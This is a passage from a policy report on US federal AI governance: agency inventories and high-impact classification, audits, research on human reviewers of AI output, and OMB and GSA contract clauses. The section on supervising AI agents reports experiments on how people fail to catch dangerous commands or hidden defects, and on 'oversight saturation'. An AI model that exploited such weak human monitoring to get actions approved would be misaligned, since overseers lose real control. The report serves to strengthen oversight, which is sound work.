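The simplest way to avoid the practices is to decide that a system is not high-impact. Agencies put 110 uses in a new group called "presumed high-impact but determined not", often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop that this definition is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler thought it would be much easier to determine whether AI played any part in the decision.

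Wirtschafter also matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the uses that agencies had labeled rights-impacting or safety-impacting, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including software that helps FBI field offices sort threats. For more than half of the 32, the agency again cited "principal basis" as its reason. Another eight uses became high-impact after not being labeled rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024. The matching misses any system that changed its name, but the results suggest that most agencies did not use the new memorandum to reclassify everything they could.

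The bigger problem may be that agencies classify similar uses of AI inconsistently. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) took uses out of the high-impact category when their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), in the same department, kept such uses in the category while noting that the output was not the sole basis for action. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact.

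ICE's Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting tool, ELITE, extracts addresses from records such as warrants and rap sheets, and officers review the leads before acting. According to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, ELITE is one of 49 AI uses that the Department of Homeland Security presumed were high-impact but then decided were not. The department says ELITE's output is not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. Tech Policy Press objects that ICE uses the tool to help decide which neighborhoods to raid. Both descriptions could be accurate, since officers can check every address and still search only the areas the software identified.

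Some downgrades are easy to defend. The Department of Energy removed the label from two Microsoft Copilot assistants at a national laboratory, and general office assistants don't seem to need it. CBP's downgrade of a mobile identity tool for travelers is more worrying, because CBP gave no reason and deleted the safeguard information it had published.

An agency can also reduce its obligations by reclassifying a system as a pilot, because pilots must follow the minimum practices only where practicable. In July, ICE moved a license plate reader back to "pilot" without explanation, although it had been operating since September 2025. ICE also deleted that system's safeguard fields, all of which had read "in progress".

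Waivers have mattered much less so far. FedScoop found that the Energy Department was one of the few agencies using one. The waiver exempts a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. Oddly, the department also lists the tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't need a waiver. Agencies have little reason to request a waiver from a practice when they can conclude that the practice doesn't apply. A rise in waivers might therefore be a good sign if it meant that agencies had stopped relying on doubtful classifications.

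### Uses missing from the public lists

Leaving a system out of the inventory does not exempt it from the practices, but it makes a violation much harder for outsiders to notice. Many omissions are legal. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to report, and other agencies can leave out AI used in national security systems or for most research. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies certify that they use certain ready-made commercial products instead of listing each one, unless the use is high-impact.

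Other omissions have no such explanation. Homeland Security's inspector general found 66 uses on an internal list that the department had left off its public one without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Mackler's *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (2026) cites records that advocacy groups obtained in a lawsuit, which show that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory listed 23. The FBI's head of AI said the bureau had approved 139 uses, more than double the number it listed publicly, according to FedScoop's *AI use case inventory*. Some of the FBI's missing uses may fall under the legal exclusions.

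### Two ICE tools

An ICE tool for translating conversations in real time has one of the better entries. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that it was "what a good disclosure looks like" because ICE named the vendor, the risks and the measures it had taken against them. But the July entry also gives June 2025 as the tool's start date, though the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. ICE therefore used a high-impact system in immigration interviews for about a year before the public record showed it.

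The dispute over Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to identify people in the field, is about what a completed entry proves. The app sends photographs of faces, fingerprints and identity documents to matching systems that CBP runs. ICE put it into operation on May 20, 2025. FedScoop (2026) reported that the app's impact assessment and monitoring were still unfinished in January 2026.

By June, ICE had answered the entry's question about monitoring with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." According to EconoTimes, the entry included no monitoring results or error rate. ICE also wrote that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models. CBP may well test them, but the public cannot tell from the entry how often the app misidentifies people on the street. In October, Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Eoghan Stafford argued that the whole inventory lacks the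 detail people need to assess particular systems.

### What outside reviewers checked

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has mostly checked whether the records are complete. In its review of the fiscal 2022 inventories, GAO found that only five of 20 agencies had given full information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, and two inventories included software that the agencies later decided was not AI. That audit came before either memorandum took effect, so it is better evidence of the quality of the inventories than of whether agencies follow the practices.

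In February 2026 GAO found that Homeland Security's latest inventory contained the required information. The inspector general's audit looked beyond the published inventory and, according to Mackler, found that the department had not done enough to show that its AI complied with the required practices, including in how it documented tests for effects on privacy and civil rights. Both findings can be true because an agency can fill in every field and still have weak evidence for its answers.

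*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, compares the compliance plans of four agencies. Homeland Security and the General Services Administration had procedures for granting waivers but did not disclose whether they had granted any. Labor expected to need none. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small agency that works with offenders in Washington, D.C., also expected none and was still writing its waiver policy. Four plans are too few to represent the government, and agencies may not follow them, but they support Langevin's argument that protection depends partly on an agency's size and staff.

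Analysts at the Center for Democracy & Technology have mainly compared successive versions of the inventories, which is how Bowman noticed that CBP had removed its earlier safeguard information. The group favors stronger protections, but anyone can check its comparison against the published files. Its guide for public agencies, *Best Practices for Public Sector AI Use Case Inventories* (2025), recommends short summaries and lists that ordinary people can search, for instance to find every system that affects Medicaid benefits.

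In September 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) described a report finding that the IRS had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. None of these reviews tested a large sample of high-impact systems to see whether the safeguards work.

### Who can enforce a memorandum

Each agency's chief AI officer oversees compliance with the minimum practices and can also waive them. Langevin notes that some of these officers have their own staff and technical training, while others hold the job on top of unrelated duties.

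OMB is the only outside office with direct authority over every agency's compliance. It can ask for reports, question a classification and tell an agency to stop. Under M-24-10 it also decided who got an extension, which gave it some leverage in late 2024. M-25-21 leaves more to the agencies. OMB works for the president, so it is likely to enforce the practices about as strictly as the White House wants. The current White House wants agencies to adopt AI faster.

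GAO and the inspectors general can investigate and embarrass an agency, but they cannot order it to turn a system off. Someone harmed by a system would probably struggle to enforce the memorandum in court, because it is an instruction within the executive branch. Outsiders have had more success suing for records. Congress could write the practices into law, though that alone might not be enough. In 2022 it required agencies by law to publish inventories, but the Small Business Administration did not publish one until spring 2026, FedScoop reported, citing a GAO review. The agency had been using machine learning against loan fraud since at least 2021.

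### Has any agency turned a system off?

US agencies probably follow the minimum practices, but there is little public evidence. The Department of Labor gave the clearest statement, telling FedScoop that it had "paused or discontinued" any use that did not meet federal standards, but it did not name any. NASA said it had removed uses that fell short, which could mean that it stopped using them or only took them off the list. Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses from deployed to retired or pre-deployment around the deadline, and the timing suggests that the memorandum influenced the change.

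The best-known retired tool is ICE's Hurricane Score, which rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond during their immigration cases. ICE had used it since February 2019. According to Mackler, one input was how closely ICE already monitored the person, so strict supervision could raise a score and then justify stricter supervision. The July inventory listed the tool as retired. Wirtschafter guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended, and nothing in the reporting links its retirement to the minimum practices. ICE also retired a résumé screening tool launched only in January.

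### Why agencies say compliance is hard

Agencies' requests for extensions in 2024 suggest that some of the minimum practices take a long time to carry out, especially independent evaluation. An agency needs an evaluator who understands the system well enough to judge it but did not help build it, and such people are scarce. Brookings counted only 160 federal listings since the start of 2025 for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Contractors also helped develop 72 percent of the deployed uses for which agencies described the development, so agency staff often have to evaluate a product that someone else made.

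Some offices told Wirtschafter that they were unsure what to report and in how much detail. The Environmental Protection Agency said in April that it was still coordinating across offices to confirm the status of its AI uses and apply the necessary safeguards. Agencies also reported difficulty complying with federal policy in GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), which found that their generative AI uses had grown about ninefold in a year. OMB's guidance is part of the problem because it does not fully address the main privacy risks, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also found that agencies sometimes lack the tools to handle those risks.

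The Energy Department set up a working group on high-impact AI, and the Labor Department wrote an impact assessment form, according to FedScoop's review of the 2025 compliance plans. Labor keeps the completed forms in what it calls a "secure repository", where the public can't read them.

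## Does a required human reviewer control the decision?

An agency can meet every minimum practice and still leave the decision to software if its reviewer approves nearly all of the output. The rater in the disability example might have full authority to overrule a score but almost never notice when one is wrong. When researchers tested radiologists, bankers, recruiters and programmers on this kind of review, they often missed a large share of the AI's mistakes, and in some experiments they also rejected a good deal of correct advice.

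### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues against treating a human reviewer as a safeguard. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection regulation does. Fourteen, including Canada's directive on automated decisions, stress that a person must keep discretion or make the final decision. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely. Green found the documents through searches, news stories and academic articles, and ten concern contested American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. The proportions therefore don't represent government policy in general.

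Green's main objection is that the evidence doesn't support any of these approaches. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites studies in which they did not. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from risk scores, frequently to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. As for "meaningful" oversight, explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

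Green also objects that a human safeguard lets an agency adopt a poor tool and blame a front-line worker when the tool fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

The Wisconsin supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld the sentence under appeal because the trial court would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that can't change any decision. The current federal rules contain a similar contradiction. OPM exempts AI that only supports an official's independent review, but an agency buys such a tool to improve the official's conclusions or reduce how much the official has to read.

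Green would keep human review but make agencies show that it works before they rely on it. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would first write a public justification. It would explain why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and give experimental evidence that people can oversee this one and decide better with it than without it. Green suggests starting with quick online tests on ordinary people, then testing the officials who would use the tool. Without such evidence, the agency would have to assume that the oversight doesn't work. A city council would then approve or reject the plan, or a federal agency would take public comments as it does for a regulation. After launch, the agency would keep tracking how staff used the tool.

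None of the surveyed policies required testing people and the algorithm together before deployment. OMB's current memorandum sets no minimum share of mistakes that a reviewer should catch.

The testing part of Green's proposal is easier to defend than the approval part. A public proceeding for every high-impact use would be slow, and agencies might respond by calling fewer systems high-impact. Testing raters on a few hundred old claims with known answers would take much less time and effort.

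### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Some reviewers have algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, and reject correct advice.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating beside them. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 percent to 19.8 percent. Experience helped, but very experienced readers' share still fell from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent.

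Other experiments found much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0 percent of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

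The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 HR and banking staff in Italy and Germany to make decisions much like those that agencies make (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

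About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told everyone who used the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI, which was biased, as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favored women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also shifted their choices against Italians.

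Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that this showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. An agency that counted overrides in this experiment would have found frequent disagreement with the AI and might have assumed that the oversight was working, even though the AI's bias was still changing who got the job.

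Participants had only a few euros at stake and knew just six facts about each applicant, so recruiters with a full file might do better. But in follow-up interviews, participants tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission concluded in its own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

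Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no automation bias in a task about judging teachers, as participants deferred no more to an algorithm's prediction than to a human expert's. But participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, soon after a scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits. They suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert. If reviewers do tend to accept mistakes that match their prejudices, a decent average catch rate could hide a much lower one for some claimants.

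### People supervising AI agents

A person who supervises an AI agent may have to approve its actions one at a time. The AI company Anthropic tested how well people do this with its coding agent, which asks permission before it runs certain commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

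Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in making human approval look weak. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. But the results fit the behavior of real users, who approved 97 percent of permission requests, although most of those commands were probably safe. The same users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, so people seem to review a single important choice more carefully than a long series of small ones.

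The automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. If similar results hold for other kinds of work, a purchasing rule that requires human approval of every step could be less safe than one that leaves routine steps to software. It would still matter who decides what the software blocks. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller laboratory study in which 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A form on which reviewers certify that they are satisfied would therefore have revealed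 very little about whether they had missed a defect.

A clearer display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with an agent that browses the web. A redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Groups of 12 are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the result is a reason not to rely on summaries of an AI's steps, which a GSA clause asks vendors to provide.

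The problem may also grow over time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who oversee a task instead of doing it lose the skill they need to judge it. Their position paper applies earlier research on automation to AI agents and reports no new experiment. The worry is plausible for a benefits office, where a rater who has spent five years only approving scores may no longer be able to rate a difficult claim alone.

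### When reviewers do catch mistakes

Some people in these studies did the job well. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that gap may be the time it takes to make the fix. More skilled programmers also fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

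Feedback may also help. Participants fixed 28 percent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after Dissanayake and colleagues had shown them their results, although practice could explain some of the gain. Seeing an obvious defect also seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious one, and one of 11 when a correct task came in between.

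AI can also make a reviewer more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking the paperwork behind default judgments in debt cases, which courts issue when the defendant doesn't respond. When reviewers had the tool's citations, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and their time per requirement fell by more than 25 percent. They were checking concrete points, such as the debtor's address or the date of the last payment. A rater judging how disabled someone is will often have no single line in the file to check.

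Another promising condition is that reviewers see the case before the algorithm's advice. Green cites experiments in which people made a preliminary decision before they saw the algorithm's suggestion, which can improve the final result. However, a rater who works through the whole claim first has already done most of the work that the software was supposed to save. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

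Reviewers need the authority to overrule, but it does not guarantee good decisions, as the American judges show. Staff did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare workers use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. A study that Green cites found that they overrode many of the score's errors. The county requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. This might prevent careless overrides, but the experiment on extra effort suggests that it could also discourage staff from correcting mistakes.

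### How many mistakes can reviewers catch in a day?

Suppose an agency's software scores 1,200 disability claims a day and gets 60 of them, or 5 percent, wrong. Each reviewer has six hours a day to read files. A quick look takes 6 minutes and catches 15 percent of the wrong scores, while a careful review takes 30 minutes and catches 60 percent. The error rate and the times are invented. The catch rates are close to those of Anthropic's testers and the advanced programmers, but they may not carry over to disability claims.

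The number of reviewers the agency needs is the number of files times the minutes per file, divided by 360. The number of mistakes they catch is the number of wrong scores in those files times the catch rate.

| Method | Files reviewed | Reviewers needed | Mistakes caught | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look at every claim | 1,200 | 20 | 9 | 51 |
| Careful review of every claim | 1,200 | 100 | 36 | 24 |
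| Careful review of a random fifth | 240 | 20 | 7 | 53 |
| Careful review of a fifth chosen for risk, containing 60 percent of the mistakes | 240 | 20 | 22 | 38 |

Twenty reviewers can look at every claim, but the agency will still send out 51 wrong decisions a day. Careful review, at about half an hour per claim, works much better but takes five times the staff. If rating a claim from scratch takes about as long, the software saves no labor. The agency gets the best results from 20 reviewers if it can identify the claims likely to be wrong and have them review only those, leaving the other 960 unreviewed.

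If the quick reviewers also wrongly overturned just 1 percent of the 1,140 correct scores, they would create about 11 mistakes while catching nine.

More accurate software makes the reviewer's job duller. If the software has a 5 percent error rate, a quick reviewer who reads 60 files a day catches a mistake about every other day. At 1 percent, the same reviewer would catch one about every 11 working days and would find it hard to keep looking closely. AI agents make review harder still because they can produce work faster than people can check it, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "oversight saturation".

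Planners sometimes assume that reviewers perform much better. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation about the federal food assistance program, assumes that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors that AI flags, and also tests 60 and 100 percent. A high figure is plausible there because reviewers can see from the flag where to look, but there is usually no flag when the AI's own score is wrong.

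Before comparing prices, agencies should also ask how much human review each product needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, one needed 39.2 percent human review and the other 29.6 percent. An agency that looked only at accuracy could choose the system that needs about a third more review from its staff.

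### What a contract would have to ask for

A clause that requires only "appropriate human oversight" would allow every method in the table. To secure real control, the agency needs a way to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch, and the vendor has to build the product to allow that measurement.

The most direct measure is a test with planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The contract would require software that lets the agency insert scores it knows are wrong into a rater's queue, record whether the rater catches them, and withdraw them before they affect anyone's payment. The agency could then set a minimum catch rate and decide in advance how to respond if raters fall below it, such as by assigning fewer files per rater, retraining, or suspending the system. The planted errors have to resemble the software's actual mistakes, including those that fit a stereotype,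 or raters will learn to spot only the planted errors.

The software should also log each override and how long the rater spent on the file. The override rate is ambiguous by itself, because 2 percent could mean accurate software or bored raters. A second rater should therefore decide a random sample of claims without seeing the score. The agency could then compare the results to estimate how many overrides were right, how many wrong scores got through, and whether either number differs between groups of claimants. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such logs are a form of workplace surveillance and that a measure loses its value once people work to the target. An agency that rewarded raters for overriding more often would probably get more bad overrides.

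For the most serious decisions, the contract can require a setting that hides the score until the rater has recorded a preliminary rating. For AI agents, the contract can list the actions that are hard to undo, such as suspending a payment or closing a claim, and require approval only for those, so that raters get a few important requests instead of hundreds of unimportant ones.

To be able to stop the system in practice, an agency needs someone on duty with the authority to suspend it without asking the vendor, and files that staff can read without the software. It also needs enough raters who can still decide claims unaided, which is one reason Mitchell and colleagues want staff to practice regularly without AI. Otherwise, turning off the software would stop people's benefits, and officials would be very reluctant to do it. The contract could require the vendor to take part in a yearly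 rehearsal of a shutdown.

Even under such a contract, the vendor can't decide how many files a rater gets each day or whether a manager penalizes slow work. The agency has to decide both in its own rules, and it should give each rater fewer files if raters start catching fewer of the planted errors.

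## How do requirements for human control get into vendors' contracts?

M-25-21's minimum practices bind agencies, not vendors, but the vendor usually controls what an agency needs to carry them out. For example, agency staff must test the disability system before launch, so the vendor has to let them run sample claims through it. They must monitor it, which is hard if the vendor keeps the logs or suddenly replaces the model. And they must turn it off if it falls short, even if the contract has three years left.

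OMB therefore wrote a second series of memoranda about what agencies should put in their contracts, and in 2026 GSA wrote a standard clause that covers many of the same topics. The clause gives agencies the power to test and suspend AI products. But it applies only to products built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, so it leaves out many of the scoring systems that affect people's benefits or liberty.

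### What OMB told agencies to ask for

OMB issued the first of these memoranda, M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, in September 2024. For rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, agencies had to obtain the documentation, such as information about training data and test results, that they needed to carry out the minimum practices. They also had to write ongoing testing and monitoring into the contract and require vendors to report serious incidents and malfunctions, generally within 72 hours.

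These terms applied to solicitations (agencies' invitations to bid) issued from March 23, 2025, and to contract extensions after that date. OMB replaced the memorandum eleven days later, on April 3, so agencies cannot have signed many contracts under it.

The replacement, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, came out on the same day as M-25-21 and applied to new solicitations from the start of October 2025. A contract for high-impact AI must let the agency comply with the minimum practices, including monitoring the system's performance and risks. Vendors must give notice before they add new AI features and may not train commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without its explicit consent. OMB also told agencies to favor American AI and avoid depending on one vendor. The memorandum doesn't cover AI embedded in common commercial products,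 such as word processors.

M-25-22 covers the disability system whatever kind of AI it uses. The memo's weakness is that it mostly lists topics for contracts to cover and leaves the wording to each agency. A large department with experienced lawyers might therefore get the right to test the live system whenever it likes, while a small agency might get a promise of "reasonable cooperation".

The third memorandum, M-26-04, deals mainly with political bias. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles": a model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and it must be politically neutral. In M-26-04, issued in December 2025, OMB turned the order into contract terms for new LLM purchases and gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures.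 At a minimum, a vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

Some of this helps with human oversight. A rater who has read about a model's known weaknesses is better prepared to question its summary of a medical file. But the principles govern what a model writes, so an agency could buy a neutral model and still let it deny claims without human review.

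### GSA's clause

Many agencies buy through GSA's contracts, so a clause in those contracts can save each agency from negotiating its own. GSA first circulated a draft in January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). On March 6 it published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a nine-page draft that vendors immediately criticized. GSA released a heavily revised draft on June 17 and the final text at the end of September.

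GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, so contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, could use the clause immediately. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19 and that officers decide whether to add it to existing ones. GSA also planned to add it on November 6 to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main set of standing contracts with commercial vendors, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley. Alston & Bird, another law firm, listed the Schedule among several government-wide contracts that GSA had in mind for the clause. An agency that buys outside GSA's contracts still has to write its own terms.

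The three versions differ a great deal:

| Subject | March draft | June draft | In force since October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI systems of all kinds | LLMs that process government data, except incidental or embedded uses | Products bought for the government in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Other firms that must comply | Anyone who provides, runs or licenses the AI | Subcontractors in four named roles | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
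| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Vendors must reduce the risk of foreign control | Conditions on foreign control, with exceptions for open-source AI |
| Political neutrality | The two "unbiased AI principles" | Largely kept | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension by the government | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Vendor's share of the cost of removing a system | Reasonable costs, if it broke the unbiased AI principles | Capped | At most 25 percent of the affected order |

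The first row matters most for human control. GSA's March draft used the broad definition of AI that Congress had written for federal agencies. If the disability system is an ordinary statistical model that learned from past claims, the March draft covered it but the final clause doesn't. If the system uses an LLM to read the medical file, the final clause applies. The final clause probably wouldn't cover a risk score like the one ICE retired in 2026. For tools the clause doesn't cover, agencies have only M-25-22 and whatever terms they negotiate.

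The narrower clause has a legal advantage. It no longer applies to AI that a contractor uses only inside its own business, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise, so it mostly sets conditions on a product the government is buying. Even the Eleventh Circuit accepted that kind of condition when it ruled against the vaccination requirement.

### Summaries of what an agent did

In the March draft, vendors had to give the government a means to carry out "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". GSA did not explain what a means of intervention was, so a vendor could have offered anything from a stop button to a telephone number. It was much more specific about traceability. A system that reasons, retrieves documents or acts as an agent had to summarize its steps between input and output. The summary had to cover at least three things:

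- **Actions and decision points.** For the agent that prepares disability files, these would include giving up on an unresponsive hospital.
- **Model routing.** Some products send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a better model. The summary had to show which model handled the request and why.
- **Sources.** The system had to list where its information came from, with direct links and the relevant excerpts.

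This would have helped with the gap M-25-21 leaves for AI agents, because a rater could see from a list of the agent's steps that a hospital record is missing.

The final clause keeps much of the paragraph. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that recommends the clause's structure to private buyers, paragraph (f) still requires a summary of intermediate actions, routing decisions and retrieval sources. The summary must now also cover access by human reviewers. The agency must be able to obtain the summary through a documented software interface, with an audit trail for administrators.

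But the vendor now owes a summary only to the extent that the system performs and records these functions. If the agent never logs its decision to give up on a hospital, there is nothing to summarize, and the vendor has complied. A vendor that lacks a required capability when it wins the contract may develop it on a best-effort basis and offer an interim substitute. Vendors had a fair case for some of this flexibility, since a company that builds on another firm's model may not be able to see everything the model does. But vendors who record less also have less to disclose. An agency that buys an agent for serious work should therefore list in its order the steps the agent must log. Zava suggests requesting one summary during the pilot and looking for what is missing.

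GSA also added a warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The warning is sensible because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a reasonable-looking process can mislead reviewers. A summary is more useful as a record of what the agent did, such as which hospitals it contacted, than as a reason to trust its conclusion.

### The ban on refusals

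The March draft also contained a rule that could have weakened human control. It gave the government a license to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the system from refusing requests "based on the Contractor's or Service Provider's discretionary policies". GSA published the draft during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models.

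An AI company can restrict its product by forbidding a use in its terms of service, putting a filter in front of the model, or training the model to decline. GSA said the rule did not require vendors to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The rule therefore seems to have targeted written policies and filters while allowing refusals that came from training.

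Suppose a vendor's policy forbids customers from using its model to refuse benefit claims unless a person reviews each refusal. Under the March draft, an agency could have ignored that policy as long as the law allowed fully automated refusals. M-25-21 might allow them too, so the vendor's policy could have been the only rule requiring human review of each case. The draft would also have given officials better oversight tools, but vendors could not have insisted that officials use them.

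Under the draft's last paragraph, an agency and a vendor could agree to change certain parts of the clause for a particular order, including the license and the ban on refusals but not the human oversight paragraph. A vendor in a strong bargaining position could therefore have kept its limits if the agency agreed, but a small vendor would have had little chance.

In June, GSA dropped the broad license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Neither Will nor Zava mentions a ban on refusals in describing the final text. GSA probably dropped the ban too, but both summaries could have left it out.

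A related duty survived with only its details changed, and vendors must still tell the government about material changes that weaken a model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints. In March, GSA wanted to be notified when a vendor loosened its limits and to stop the vendor from applying limits of its own choosing. These aims are compatible if the government wants to decide for itself which limits apply, but they left vendors very little room for judgment.

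### Why a vendor can't rely on its usual terms

Software companies normally sell under their own license terms. A federal contract can include both these terms and the government's clauses, so it needs an order of precedence to settle conflicts. GSA's March draft treated the AI clause as part of the schedule of supplies and services, which ranks first in that order. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) warned that the clause would override a seller's commercial license terms.

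GSA's final clause still prevails over conflicting company policies, terms of service and other commercial agreements, including those a user accepts by clicking or just by visiting a website. The clause gives the agency the right to run automated tests, so the agency can run them even if a vendor's standard license forbids it.

However, precedence matters only where terms conflict. If the final clause no longer bans refusals and no longer grants a license for every lawful purpose, a vendor's rule about human review would not obviously conflict with it and could remain in effect.

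### How the duties reach other firms

The company that signs the contract often doesn't make the model. An integrator might sell the agency its disability file assistant, rent the model from an AI lab and run everything on a third company's cloud. The government would have a contract only with the integrator.

GSA's first solution, in its March draft, was to make the contractor responsible for the compliance of any "Service Provider", defined as a firm that provides, operates or licenses the AI without being a party to the contract. If an AI lab broke the clause, the integrator that held the contract would be liable, even if it had no power to make the much larger lab change its practices. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) called the draft "a big deal" for contractors and potentially for their subcontractors and service providers.

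According to PubKGroup's summary, the June draft named four roles in the supply chain, including the developer and the system operator, and required the contractor to pass the relevant duties down to subcontractors in those roles. Nvidia objected that obligations should depend on who handles the data rather than who developed the model. GSA largely adopted that principle. It removed the role definitions and now defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies the contractor in connection with the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data.

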